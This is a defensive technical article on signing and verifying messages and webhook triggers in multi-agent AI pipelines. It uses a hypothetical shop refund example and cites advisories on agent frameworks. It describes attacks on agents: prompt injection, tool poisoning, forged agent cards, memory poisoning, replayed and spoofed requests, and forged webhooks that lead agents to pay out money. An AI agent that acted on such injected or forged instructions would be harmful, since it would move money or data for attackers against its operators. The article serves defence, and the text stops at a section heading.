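# Authenticating Messages and Triggers in Multi-Agent Systems with Signatures and Verified Identities

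## Forged messages in automated pipelines and what a signature proves

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that pass messages to one another to complete a task. Each agent is a program in which a language model reads incoming text, chooses a next step and calls tools such as a database query or a payment service. Often one agent, the orchestrator, receives the request, divides it and directs the others. Many of these systems are started by a trigger instead of a person. The trigger can be an email, a timer, a message in a queue, or a webhook, which is an HTTP request that another company's service sends to report an event.

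Two recent open standards carry much of this traffic. Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, in November 2024, and Google proposed the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), for messages between agents, in April 2025 (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*).

In many systems, the receiving agent acts on a message because it has the right format and arrived at the right address. Message authentication checks who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. Browsers, banks and software updates have depended on it for decades. Agents need it for the same reasons, and also because of the way language models take in text.

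### A refund on order 4417

In a hypothetical online shop, a customer writes that the lamp she ordered arrived broken. The shop's help-desk service receives her message and sends a webhook to a support agent, which acts as the orchestrator. The support agent looks up order 4417, reads the refund policy in a memory store that several agents share, and puts a request to refund $85 on that order in a queue. The payments agent takes the request from the queue and calls a refund tool, which sends money from the shop's account without any employee having seen any of these steps.

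An attacker can steal that money by inserting one false message upstream of the payments agent, without tampering with the agent's own software. The message can enter at the trigger, on the link between the agents, in a published description, or in a store that holds messages and facts.

The trigger is the most exposed, because the webhook address has to accept requests from the internet. Anyone who learns the address can send a fake complaint in the help desk's format. Developers tend to trust the link between the support agent and the payments agent because it lies inside the shop's network.

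A less obvious way to attack a pipeline is through the descriptions that agents and tools publish. Under A2A, each agent publishes an agent card, a JSON file with its name, skills, address and authentication requirements, and other agents read the card to decide whom to contact. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an attacker who registers a fake peer agent with a cloned descriptor, so the other agents accept it and send it their coordination messages. In the shop, the support agent would send its refund requests to the attacker. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agents with different owners, covers a related attack in which an agent falsely claims to come from a trusted developer or to have capabilities it lacks. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) describes two attacks that involve tools: "tool poisoning", where a malicious MCP server hides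 instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads as part of its context, and the "rug pull", where someone modifies a server that was previously safe.

Attackers can also plant false information in stored data. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat catalogue from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes a hypothetical attack on a customer-service application. The attacker corrupts the application's shared memory with incorrect refund policies, other agents consult it, and the business loses money. A false entry in memory keeps affecting agents long after the attacker has gone, and it may carry no sender's name.

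### Spoofing, tampering and replay

Spoofing is sending a message that falsely claims to come from someone else. In the shop, an outsider with access to the queue spoofs the support agent by writing a request in its name to refund $85 on order 4417.

In-transit tampering alters a genuine message. The support agent requests $85, and someone who controls a machine along the route changes the amount to $850 before the payments agent receives it.

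In a replay attack, the attacker records the genuine request and sends it four more times. Every byte is authentic, but the shop pays out $425 for one lamp. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a study of an open-source agent, points to a wider form of this problem, in which trust between agents may depend on cached approvals, past interactions or time-limited tokens, and an attacker can reuse that trust in a situation that no longer warrants it.

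OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The seventh entry, ASI07, is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, describes it as covering agent-to-agent messages that attackers can spoof, alter or replay. He attributes the problem to running internal message buses, the shared channels over which agents exchange plans and results, without integrity checks or sender authentication. The entry also covers missing "semantic validation", meaning that nobody checks whether a message's content makes sense. He recommends message signing and mutual authentication for prevention and detection.

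It is harder to say how much real damage ASI07 has caused. Announcing the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that spoofed messages between agents "misdirected entire clusters", and they insist that the risks are not theoretical. But they name an incident or exploit for six of the ten entries, and ASI07 is not one of them. Laboratory evidence is easier to find. Kong and colleagues attacked systems built on MCP and A2A and report that they could cause severe damage with little effort. Other researchers have measured how often attacks on agents' messages succeed, with and without signatures.

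### Instructions and data in one channel

An ordinary refund program expects an order number and an amount in fixed fields. If a customer types "approve all refunds" into the comment box, the program only stores the text, because its code doesn't treat comments as commands.

A language-model agent has no fixed boundary between data and instructions. Its operator's instructions, the customer's complaint, tool outputs and other agents' messages all reach the model as text in one sequence, and the model infers from the wording which parts to act on. OWASP's catalogue lists this missing boundary as the weakness behind attacks that redirect an agent's goals. These attacks usually use prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. Research has concentrated on attacks of this kind. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities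 in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) screened 743 records, kept 85 papers, and found that 66% of them dealt with the input side of the agent, where prompt injection belongs. It also notes that multi-agent systems open a new channel for message injection and impersonation.

An attacker can type "from the support agent" or "signature verified" at the top of a message as easily as the support agent can, so neither line proves who sent the message. A model may well detect a clumsy forgery, but it relies on style and plausibility, which the attacker controls. The check therefore has to run in ordinary code, outside the model, on something an attacker cannot produce by writing convincing text.

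Stricter message formats help only partly. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) compares agents that converse freely with agents that pass structured messages along fixed routes. Free conversation allows nuance and persuasion, so a compromised agent can persuade its peers to accept errors as truth. Fixed routes are easier to audit, but an attacker can hide instructions in a metadata field if the filters scan only the main content. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* describes how false messages spread through shared channels, summaries and persistent memory. If the support agent summarises a forged complaint for the payments agent, the summary is the support agent's own text, and the payments agent cannot tell that an outsider supplied the substance.

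### Hashes, shared secrets and key pairs

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common, outputs 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, but the output for a request for $850 has no visible relation to the output for $85, and nobody has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 output. So if the payments agent already had the correct hash from a reliable source, it could detect any change in the request. A hash sent with the message does not protect against an attacker, who can change the message and compute a new hash.

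The remedy is to mix in a secret. A message authentication code of the kind called HMAC is a tag computed from the message *m* and a key *K* that sender and receiver share:

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = H((*K* ⊕ opad) ‖ H((*K* ⊕ ipad) ‖ *m*))

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, opad and ipad are fixed published constants, and *K* is first padded to the hash function's block length. With SHA-256, someone who sees the simpler tag H(*K* ‖ *m*) can compute a valid tag for a longer message that begins with *m*, without learning *K*. The outer hash prevents this. To check a message, the receiver recomputes the tag with its own copy of *K* and checks that it matches the one received.

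HMACs are fast and simple, but the sender and receiver hold the same key, so either of them could have made any given tag. If the payments agent pays $850 and produces a tagged request for $850 to justify the payment, the shop's accountant cannot tell from the tag whether the payments agent wrote the request itself. If ten agents share one key, each can pose as any of the other nine.

Digital signatures remove this ambiguity with two keys. The signer generates a private key, which it keeps to itself, and a matching public key, which it may hand to anyone:

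σ = Sign(private key, *m*)

Verify(public key, *m*, σ) = accept or reject

In practice, nobody without the private key can produce a σ that passes verification for a new message. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, has 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures. The payments agent, the accountant and the payment provider can all check the support agent's request, but none of them can forge one, so the shop can use the signature as evidence in later disputes. *InterSAGE* lists six threats, including an agent that denies having made a financial transfer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends signed messages because they let the receiver prove that a specific sender issued a specific message.

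A valid signature shows that a message was signed with a particular key, but someone still has to establish that the key belongs to the support agent. A thief who copies the private key can produce equally valid signatures, so protecting that key matters a great deal. A signature also covers only the signed bytes. If the support agent signs the order number and the amount but not the account that receives the money, an attacker can change the account without invalidating the signature. An attacker can also resend a signed message, and its signature will still be valid. To prevent this replay, the sender includes a value it uses only once (a nonce) in the signed bytes, and the receiver rejects any message whose nonce it has already seen.

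### Connections, relays and queues

Most services already encrypt their connections with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. To start a connection, the server presents a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority confirms with its own signature that a public key belongs to a name. The client checks the certificate, and the two sides agree on temporary keys that prevent outsiders from reading the traffic or changing it unnoticed. Ordinary, or one-way, TLS authenticates only the server, while in mutual TLS the client also presents a certificate, so each side authenticates the other. Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns in *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities* that one-way TLS combined with shared API keys leaves enough ambiguity for one agent to impersonate another.

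If the support agent had a direct mutual TLS connection to the payments agent, the payments agent would know who was at the other end and that nobody had altered the request in transit. With a queue, the support agent sends the request to the queue service, which decrypts and stores it, and an hour later the payments agent collects it over a separate connection. The payments agent sees the queue service's certificate, so the connection doesn't show who put the request in the queue or whether somebody edited it while it was stored. Load balancers and proxies that decrypt and re-encrypt traffic create the same gap for a shorter time. Encrypting the stored queue keeps thieves from reading it, but anyone with permission to write to the queue can still add a false request.

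AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* gives this as the main reason to sign the message itself. The sending agent attaches a signature that stays with the request through every intermediary, and the receiver verifies it before acting. AWS considers TLS with authentication typically sufficient for direct traffic inside one trust zone, a group of agents that the operator protects as a unit. AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* describes five maturity levels. Systems that rely on transport encryption alone are at the lowest level, and signing messages that cross zones or pass through queues comes at the third. AWS sells the key service it recommends for signing, but the argument about queues applies to keys from any supplier.

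The AWS advice recommends a separate key pair for each trust zone and also describes signatures as proof that a specific agent sent the message. But if every agent in a zone signs with the same key, a valid signature proves only that some agent in the zone signed the message. Proving which agent signed requires a separate key for each agent.

Zhang (2026), in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises internet protocols, observes that transport security does not keep the meaning of a conversation intact across several agents. Signing does not fully solve this problem. A signature remains valid if a relay passes on the same bytes, but not if an agent rewrites them. Once the support agent has paraphrased the complaint, the help desk's signature no longer covers what the payments agent reads.

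### Four questions about one request

When the $85 request reaches the payments agent, the agent needs to know who sent it, whether anyone altered it, whether the sender may ask for this, and whether its contents are true. If the signing key belongs to the sender and is still secret, a valid signature shows who sent the request and that nobody altered the bytes it covers. It doesn't show that the sender has permission or that the contents are true. The table shows how a payments agent would handle five requests if it held the right public key for every agent in the shop and checked only signatures.

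| Request | Signature check | What would stop the payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outsider writes it in the support agent's name | Fails | The check itself |
| Someone changes $85 to $850 in the queue | Fails | The check itself |
| An attacker sends the genuine request a second time | Passes | A record of requests already handled |
| The stock-keeping agent signs a refund request | Passes | A list of agents that may order refunds |
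| The support agent signs a refund for an undamaged lamp | Passes | Evidence about the lamp |

The shop has to write down the rules on permission. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* recommends that agents accept instructions only from authorised coordinators, which would stop the stock-keeping agent. A harder case is the "confused deputy", which OWASP describes as an agent that a user with fewer privileges tricks into doing what the user could not do directly. If a customer's wording leads the support agent to order a refund, which the agent may do but the customer may not, the payments agent receives a correctly signed request from an authorised sender. Zhang finds that, across agent systems in general, it is often unclear whom an agent represents and what authority it has.

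A signature also doesn't prove that a message is true. OWASP describes an agent that misreads a suspicious financial transaction as legitimate, after which later agents validate the mistake and act on it. If every message in that chain were signed, every signature would still verify. To find out whether the lamp is broken, the shop has to check evidence outside the message, such as a photograph, the carrier's damage report or the customer's earlier claims.

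## Checking the triggers that start a pipeline

The help desk's webhook is the only message in the refund pipeline that has to come from the open internet. If a forged complaint gets through, the support agent will write and sign a refund request based on it, and every later signature check will pass. The shop therefore has to verify the webhook before any agent reads it.

HTTPS alone doesn't prove who sent a request. When Stripe, the payment company, reports that a bank has confirmed a payment or that a customer disputes a charge, it makes an HTTPS request to the merchant's server. One-way TLS proves the merchant's identity to Stripe, but not Stripe's identity to the merchant. Most providers fill this gap with an HMAC. The receiver registers an address, the provider issues a secret for it, and the provider then sends every event with a tag computed from that secret.

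### From raw bytes to a stored complaint

Suppose the help desk reports the broken lamp at 14:00:00 UTC on 1 October 2026. In Unix time, which counts seconds from the start of 1970, that moment is 1790863200. The request has a JSON body and three headers, which hold an event identifier, the timestamp and the tag. AgentMail's *Webhook Verification*, the documentation of a service that gives agents their own email inboxes, describes the same three headers. The help desk computes the tag like this:

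tag = HMAC-SHA256(secret, identifier ‖ "." ‖ timestamp ‖ "." ‖ body)

The shop's server then works through the request in order:

1. It keeps the body as the exact bytes that arrived. Web frameworks often parse JSON automatically, and if the shop writes the parsed data out again, the spacing, the order of the fields or the form of a number may change (85.00 may become 85.0). The check would then fail on a genuine event.
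2. It computes the HMAC over the identifier, the timestamp and the raw body with its own copy of the secret. If a header or the secret is missing, it refuses the request.
3. It compares the two tags in constant time. An ordinary comparison stops at the first byte that differs, so its running time hints at how much of a guessed tag was right. A constant-time comparison examines every byte whatever the result.
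4. It compares the timestamp with its own clock and refuses anything more than 300 seconds away in either direction.
5. It inserts the identifier into a database table that accepts each value only once. If the identifier is already there, the server answers with a success code and does nothing more.
6. It parses the JSON and stores the complaint for the support agent.

A request that fails the check gets an error code (400 in AgentMail's published sample code), and no part of the request reaches a model.

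The genuine complaint arrives at 14:00:02 and passes. An attacker who has found a copy, perhaps in a server log or on a proxy that decrypts traffic, sends it again at 14:03. The tag is still correct and the timestamp is only 180 seconds old, but the identifier is already in the table, so the receiver ignores the copy. At 14:20 the copy is 1,200 seconds old and fails the timestamp check. The attacker can't fix this by writing a newer timestamp into the header, because the tag covers the timestamp. Otherwise a captured event would stay usable indefinitely. *The Webhook Security Gap Hiding in Most SaaS Apps*, a post on the blog of the software company Redwerk, recommends rejecting anything older than a few minutes.

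Providers differ in what the tag covers. Stripe signs the timestamp and the body, which contains the identifier, so the receiver has to parse the verified body before it can record the identifier. Meta's tag on WhatsApp events covers only the body, so the receiver has to take both the identifier and the time from fields inside it.

The table of identifiers also protects the shop when a provider resends a genuine event because the receiver didn't answer in time. Treating the resent event as new would make the shop pay $85 twice. *Stripe Webhooks in Production* describes a similar mistake with a customer who signed up for a paid plan. The server took too long to answer, so Stripe sent the event again nine seconds later, and the code created a second workspace. The customer's data was split between the two workspaces, and the customer cancelled a week later.

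Agents make this more likely, since a model that looks up an order and reads a policy can easily take longer than the provider will wait for a response. The server should therefore store the complaint, answer at once, and let the agent work from the stored copy. Sample code from the security vendor Penetrify looks up the identifier, handles the event and only then marks it as processed, so a retry that arrives while the first delivery is still in progress would pass the lookup. If the server records the identifier first, a crash just afterwards loses the complaint, because the retry looks like a duplicate. Saving the identifier and the complaint in one database transaction avoids both problems.

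The shop should keep each identifier for at least as long as the provider keeps retrying, which can be days. Ten minutes is enough to stop an attacker's copies if the timestamp check allows 300 seconds on each side, because the check rejects any copy that arrives later. Genuine retries can arrive much later and still pass the check, because Stripe gives each one a fresh timestamp and a new tag.

### Webhooks signed with a private key

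Some providers use a digital signature instead of an HMAC. The telephone-service company Telnyx and the chat platform Discord sign webhooks with Ed25519. The receiver still needs the raw body, the time window and the record of identifiers, but it verifies the signature with the provider's public key instead of comparing a secret tag.

The main advantage of a signature over an HMAC is that the receiver doesn't have to store a secret that can be used to forge events. With an HMAC, the secret is on the shop's server, and often also in a configuration file or on a developer's laptop. Anyone who reads it can forge help-desk events to that shop. An attacker can't forge events with the public key alone, but could do so by replacing the key in the shop's configuration. A signature, unlike an HMAC tag, also gives the shop evidence in a dispute with the help desk.

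Public-key webhooks have a weakness when a provider signs for all its customers with one key. An attacker could open an account at the same help desk, file a complaint there, and forward the signed event to the lamp shop, where the signature would verify. The receiver therefore has to check that the signed bytes name its own account. A separate HMAC secret for each address prevents this attack without that check.

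In practice, the provider chooses the scheme and the shop has to use it. For one sender and one receiver, an HMAC is adequate if the secret is well kept, and the choice of scheme matters less than whether the receiver runs the check at all. Discord tests whether receivers run it by sending requests with deliberately invalid signatures to the addresses that developers register, and it removes any address that accepts them.

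### Endpoints without a check

Vulnerability databases list many agent products that failed to check their triggers. Each publicly reported flaw normally receives a CVE number, which different databases use to identify the same flaw.

TypeBot, a tool for building chatbots, had a WhatsApp endpoint that ignored the signature Meta attaches to every delivery. According to *CVE-2026-39969* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the endpoint's address contained identifiers for the workspace and the stored credentials. These identifiers appeared in web server logs and Meta's configuration dashboard, and people could share them while setting up an integration. Anyone who had them could start the bot's conversations, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-39969* (2026) adds that the forged messages could reach external services with the workspace owner's credentials. Version 3.17.0 fixed the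 flaw.

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for multi-agent systems, had the same omission in its connection to AgentMail, even though AgentMail publishes sample code for the check. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61428* (2026), an unauthenticated attacker could submit an invented email with any sender address. The lists of allowed and blocked senders gave no protection because they relied on that address. The attacker could also make the agent send its reply to an address of their choice. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61436* (2026) describes forged "message received" events that start an agent with arbitrary content.

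VulnCheck's *PraisonAI AgentMail before 4.6.78 Message Injection via Webhook* and *PraisonAI before 4.6.78 Missing Webhook Signature Verification* probably describe the same missing check, reported by two people. Both affect versions before 4.6.78 and concern the signatures on AgentMail webhooks. The first gives a score of 6.9 out of 10 and rates the possible damage to data integrity as low, while the second gives 8.8 and rates it as high. The scores may differ because the harm depends on which tools users have connected, and the person scoring the framework doesn't know that. A forged email does little harm if the agent only drafts replies, but it can cost money if the agent has a refund tool.

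Sometimes developers had already built part of the signature check but did not use it. The workflow platform n8n has a component that starts a workflow when a Stripe event arrives. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21894* (2026) reports that the component created and stored a signing secret when it registered its address with Stripe, but never used the secret to check incoming requests. Anyone who knew the address could start the workflow by sending a request that named an event type it was waiting for. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33143* (2026) describes a similar gap in OneUptime, a monitoring product. Its handler for WhatsApp status updates did not verify Meta's signature, although the same code base already verified Slack's. Forged updates could suppress alerts and corrupt the audit trail. When each handler has its own check, a developer who adds a new handler can forget to include one. It is safer to send every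 webhook through one shared function that verifies the request before passing it on.

### Missing secrets

A subtler failure occurs when code contains a correct check but doesn't always run it. *PYSEC-2026-3523* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source packages, describes this fault in PraisonAI's bots for WhatsApp and the issue tracker Linear. The functions that verified signatures were correct and compared tags in constant time, but the bots called them only if the operator had configured a secret. A fresh installation had none, so the bots accepted any request as genuine. An attacker could forge a message from any WhatsApp contact, and the agent would treat it as genuine. Forged Linear events could make the agent act on and comment on issues that no real event had mentioned.

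Code fails open if it lets a message through when its check cannot run, and fails closed if it refuses the message. Failing open is convenient during development, when nobody has set up the secret yet and a bot that rejects everything looks broken. It becomes dangerous when the same installation goes into service. GitLab's *GHSA-fc26-m9pf-v56q* (2026) reports that the Linear bot listened on every network interface and logged a warning if the secret was absent, so the bot would appear to work to an operator who never read the log.

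The fix, released in version 4.6.59, is to fail closed. OSV recommends that the software refuse every webhook with code 403 when it has no secret, and also refuse to start the bot. To run an unprotected bot for testing, an operator would have to turn on an option whose name marks it as insecure. Refusing to start is the more useful measure because the operator notices the problem immediately rather than after an attack. A team can guard against the fault returning with an automated test that sends unsigned requests with and without a secret configured and checks that both are refused.

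An empty secret can be as bad as a skipped check. New API, an open-source gateway that sells access to language models, used the empty string as its default secret for Stripe webhooks. HMAC accepts an empty key, so anyone could compute a valid tag. According to GitLab, attackers could credit their accounts with usage quota they had not paid for. The code that added the quota also never checked that the payment method on the order matched the service reporting the payment, so a forged Stripe event could complete an order placed through a different payment company.

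This pattern still occurs. In December 2026, Drupal's *Stripe API* (2026) announced a critical flaw in a module for the website-building system Drupal. When a site had no signing secret, the module didn't sufficiently verify webhooks and passed forged events to other modules as genuine. The module isn't agent software, but a pipeline that starts from such a module inherits the flaw.

Positive Technologies' *Stripe webhook signature validation bypass in 1.5K+ web apps* (2026), a security company's summary dated 13 May, gives the broadest figure on this problem. It reports that researchers at SecurityScanner.dev tested about 6,000 web applications and found that 1,542, roughly one in four, accepted forged Stripe events with no signature header. A forged event announcing a completed checkout could mark an order as paid or unlock a paid feature.

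The proportion is hard to interpret because the summary doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 6,000 applications. A sample with many small, hastily built sites would give a higher figure than a sample of established shops. The summary also doesn't define "accepted". A server can return a success code and then discard the event, and the summary says only that a forged event may trigger an action if the application trusts it. Nor does it separate applications that run agents from the rest. Still, more than a thousand live applications responded incorrectly to a forged event, which fits the advisories in showing that the mistake is common and doesn't depend on any one framework.

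### Proxies and development tunnels

A webhook check can also go wrong when the server is behind a reverse proxy, as many are. The proxy receives each request from the internet and passes it on, so the application sees the proxy's IP address and an internal host name. The proxy reports the original ones in headers such as Forwarded or those that begin with X-Forwarded. Some webhook checks need that information. Twilio, a telephone-service company, includes the endpoint's full public URL in the bytes it signs, and the receiver has to reconstruct that URL to verify the signature.

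These headers are ordinary text that any client can write. GCVE's *GHSA-3M3Q-X3GJ-F79X* (2026) reports that some installations of the optional voice-call plugin for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, accepted forwarded headers from anyone and used them to determine the request properties checked in verification. If no trusted proxy overwrote the headers, an outsider could influence the check and get a false voice-call event accepted. The flaw, CVE-2026-28465, affected versions before 2026.2.3. OpenClaw's fix ignores forwarded headers unless the operator has listed the proxy as trusted. Operators who can't upgrade can have the outermost server strip the headers from every request.

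The second voice-call flaw, CVE-2026-29606, came from an OpenClaw option meant to help developers who use ngrok's free tier. Developers often use ngrok, a service that gives a local program a temporary public address, to receive webhooks on a laptop. The ngrok program on the laptop passes requests on, so they seem to come from the laptop itself. The option skipped Twilio's signature check for such local connections. When it was on and the public address was active, OpenClaw accepted requests from anywhere on the internet without a valid signature.

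OSV's *GHSA-c37p-4qqg-3p76* (2026) describes narrow conditions, since the plugin and the option were both off by default and the endpoint had to be reachable from outside. The fix, in version 2026.2.14, keeps the option but no longer lets it skip the signature check. The option now only lets the software use forwarded headers from a local connection, so that it can reconstruct the public address and verify Twilio's signature correctly. The software had originally computed the wrong address, and the old option hid that problem by skipping verification.

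### Duplicates that the record misses

OpenClaw's voice-call code also had four flaws in replay detection within a few months of 2026. In each case, the software had a working signature check and a record of past requests but still accepted replayed requests.

The first concerned Twilio. GitLab's *GHSA-gcj7-r3hg-m7w6* (2026) explains that the software recognised duplicates by a token in a header that Twilio's signature doesn't cover. Someone could therefore change only that token and present an old request as a new one, with its signature still valid. In another Twilio flaw, which GitLab (2026) lists as CVE-2026-32053, the software generated a random identifier each time it parsed an event, so it never recognised a second copy as a duplicate.

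OpenClaw's checks on requests from Telnyx and Plivo, another telephone-service company, had a different weakness. They could mistake a copy of an earlier request for a new one if it was written differently. GitLab's *GHSA-m958-864j-xq5w* (2026) reports that OpenClaw treated a Telnyx signature in Base64, a way of writing bytes as text, and the same signature in the variant Base64URL as two distinct requests, although both decode to the same bytes and pass verification. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41395* (2026), the Plivo signature check put the parameters in the web address into a fixed order before verifying them, but the replay record used a hash of the address exactly as it arrived. Reordering the parameters therefore changed the hash but left the signature valid.

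The remedy is the same in all four cases. The software should detect duplicates using a value from the signed data, in the form it verified, and not from text that anyone can alter without breaking the signature.

### The platform that signed and the person who wrote

Once the check works, the shop knows that the help desk sent the complaint and that nobody changed it, but it still knows very little about the customer. If she types that the manager has approved $850, the help desk's tag covers that sentence just as it covers her order number, but it proves only that the help desk received those words.

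The gap is widest on platforms where anyone can write. For example, a coding agent might start whenever somebody comments on a software project. The hosting platform signs the event, and the signature is valid whether the comment comes from the project's maintainer or a stranger's new account. The signed event includes the account name, and it is reasonable to trust the platform that this account wrote the comment, but the project has to decide whether the account may direct the agent. GitHub's events include a field showing the commenter's connection to the project, such as member or none, and ordinary code can read it and refuse to start the agent for strangers.

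Even an authorised commenter may paste in someone else's text, such as an error report that contains hidden instructions. The guide *Email Webhook Security for Agents* recommends treating every inbound event as untrusted until the webhook, content, sender's identity, any attachments and requested action have each passed a check. It recommends verifying the provider first, before any model receives the content.

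The shop can narrow the gap by checking requests against its own records. Penetrify advises using the customer identifier stored at sign-up to find the affected account in the receiver's database, rather than relying on an account named in the request. In the refund pipeline, the server would take the help desk's customer identifier from the verified event, look up that customer's orders, and refuse the complaint if order 4417 is not among them, without considering the complaint's free text.

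### Email as a trigger

Email adds a step before the webhook. A customer's mail server delivers the message to the shop's mail provider, which then sends a webhook to the agent. The webhook signature covers only the second step. To authenticate the first, mail servers use three mechanisms that rely on records in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names.

| Mechanism | What the receiving server checks | Domain that a pass authenticates | Why genuine mail may fail |
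| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPF | Whether the domain's published list includes the IP address of the sending server | The return address used for delivery, which readers rarely see | Someone forwards it through another server |
| DKIM | A signature over the body and selected headers, against a public key in DNS | The domain named in the signature, which may differ from the From line | A mailing list edits the subject or adds a footer |
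| DMARC | Whether the domain in the From line matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM | The domain in the From line | Neither of the others passes for that domain |

For an agent, DMARC is the result that matters, because SPF and DKIM can both pass for a domain unrelated to the address the agent sees. A DMARC pass shows that the message was sent from a server or signed with a key that the owner of the From domain authorised, but it does not identify a person. At a large public mail service, where the provider controls which address each account may use, a pass is fairly good evidence that someone logged in to that account wrote the message. At a small company whose server lacks such controls, one employee may be able to send as another. A message also passes if it comes from a thief with the customer's password, or from an attacker who registers a domain one letter away from the real one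 and sets up all three mechanisms correctly. To catch the lookalike domain, the server should compare the full address with the one on the order, character by character.

A message can fail authentication and still be delivered. Domain owners publish a DMARC policy that asks receivers to reject failing mail, quarantine it or do nothing, and many choose the last, so the agent's server has to check the result itself. The mail provider usually writes the result into a header called Authentication-Results. An attacker can add a header with the same name before sending the message, so the server can trust only the one the shop's own provider added. Forwarding and mailing lists can make honest mail fail, so the shop would do better to send failures to an employee than to delete them. A few extra manual reviews are worthwhile when the agent can pay out money.

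None of the three establishes that the message's contents are true. *Email Webhook Security for Agents* lists forged reply history among the risks. A customer's reply often includes a copy of the earlier exchange, which the sender can edit freely. A quoted line in which the shop's manager agrees to a refund is therefore text the customer supplied. If the agent needs the earlier exchange, it should read the copies in the shop's own mailbox.

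### Sources that cannot sign

Some services don't sign their webhooks. The simplest substitute is for the server to use only the identifier in the request and fetch the current record from the service over a connection it opens itself, where TLS authenticates the service. Penetrify recommends this for subscriptions even when the events are signed, because a forged event then causes only an unnecessary lookup. Stripe supports a similar design with "thin" events, which leave the receiver to fetch the details. In the shop, a false notice about order 4417 would lead the server to request a nonexistent complaint from the help desk, and the run would end there.

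Fetching the record confirms only what the service holds, so the customer's words still need the same caution. It also requires the service to have an interface for reading data. If the service has one, the shop can check for new complaints every minute and drop the public address altogether. This adds a delay and many empty requests, which hardly matters for refunds.

Other substitutes are weaker. A secret token in a header shows that the caller knows the token, but it doesn't cover the body, and anyone who sees one request can reuse the token. Including the token in the web address puts it in the same logs that exposed TypeBot's identifiers. Accepting requests only from the service's published IP addresses keeps out casual attackers, but other customers of the same cloud provider may share those addresses, and behind a proxy the check again depends on forwarded headers.

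If the source is a device or an old program inside the company, a small relay next to it can sign its messages. The relay reads the source's output over a local connection, adds an identifier and a timestamp, and attaches an HMAC before forwarding the message. The signature proves that the relay sent the message, so how far it can be trusted depends on who else can reach the relay. A timer involves no outside message, but the scheduler often starts the agent by calling a web address, which needs the same check as the help desk's webhook.

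If a source allows none of this, the shop can limit what the trigger starts. After an unsigned notice, an agent might look up an order and draft a reply, but issue the refund only after an employee approves it.

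## Giving agents and publishers identities that can be verified

The help desk gave its webhook secret to the shop directly, so the shop knew whose secret it was. The payments agent needs similar evidence that the key used to sign the $85 request belongs to the support agent.

Any program can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second, and a public key doesn't identify the person, company or agent that holds it. If the payments agent accepted whatever public key came with a request, a forger could sign the request, attach their own key, and the signature would verify. Someone the payments agent already trusts therefore has to connect the key with a name. There are several ways to do this, and they differ mainly in whom the receiver has to trust.

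### Pinned keys and certificate authorities

The simplest method is to pin keys, which means storing each sender's name and public key in a file on the payments agent's server. The payments agent looks up "support agent" in this file and ignores any key that comes with the message. The security of this method depends on who can edit the file and how each key got there, and not on anyone outside the shop. An administrator who copies a key from a chat message without checking it could pin an attacker's key.

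Pinning suits systems with only a few agents. If ten agents all exchange messages, each needs a list of the other nine agents' keys, and the operator has to update nine lists whenever one agent gets a new key. A common shortcut is trust on first use, where the receiver stores the first key it sees under a name and then refuses any other key for that name. SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers, works this way. The shortcut fails if an attacker uses the name before the real sender does.

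With a certificate authority, as in TLS, every receiver stores only the authority's public key instead of a list. The support agent sends its certificate with the request. The payments agent checks the authority's signature, the name and the expiry date on the certificate, then uses the key in it to check the request. When the shop adds an agent, it issues one certificate and changes nothing at the receivers.

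Anyone who controls the authority's key can create any identity. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors forged login tokens with a stolen commercial signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US government agency. Certificates depend on their issuer's key in the same way. For its own agents, the shop should run a private authority and accept no other. The public authorities that browsers trust only confirm control of a domain name, which doesn't show which program behind that domain wrote a message.

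### Short-lived certificates for running programs

Before issuing a certificate, the authority must verify that the program requesting it is the support agent. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), an open standard for identifying running programs, or "workloads", relies on evidence from the machine rather than a password, which anyone could copy and use to get the certificate.

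Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes how this works. The program sends an attestation service evidence about its environment, including the code image, the platform it runs on and what launched it. If the evidence checks out, the service issues a short-lived identity document tied to a unique identifier. In the shop, an administrator would first write a rule that gives the name spiffe://shop.example/support-agent to any program started from the support agent's image on the shop's own servers. The agent never has to store a permanent password, and a stolen document soon expires.

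The receiver now trusts the attestation service, the platform that reports what is running, and whoever writes the rules. An attacker who can start a program from the right image in the right place will get the support agent's name by the normal procedure. The rules also determine how precise the name is. If they give twenty copies of the support agent the same name, the name doesn't show which copy requested a refund.

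The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) goes further by proposing to tie each agent's short-lived identity to verifiable claims, such as a signature over its current code and model, and to check both the identity and the claims at every critical operation. An operator could then isolate an agent whose code someone had altered. But a language-model agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, its memory and the messages it has read, and a signature over its code and model covers none of these. If a prompt injection in a customer's complaint succeeds, the support agent follows the injected instructions while still holding a valid certificate.

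### Keys published on a web domain

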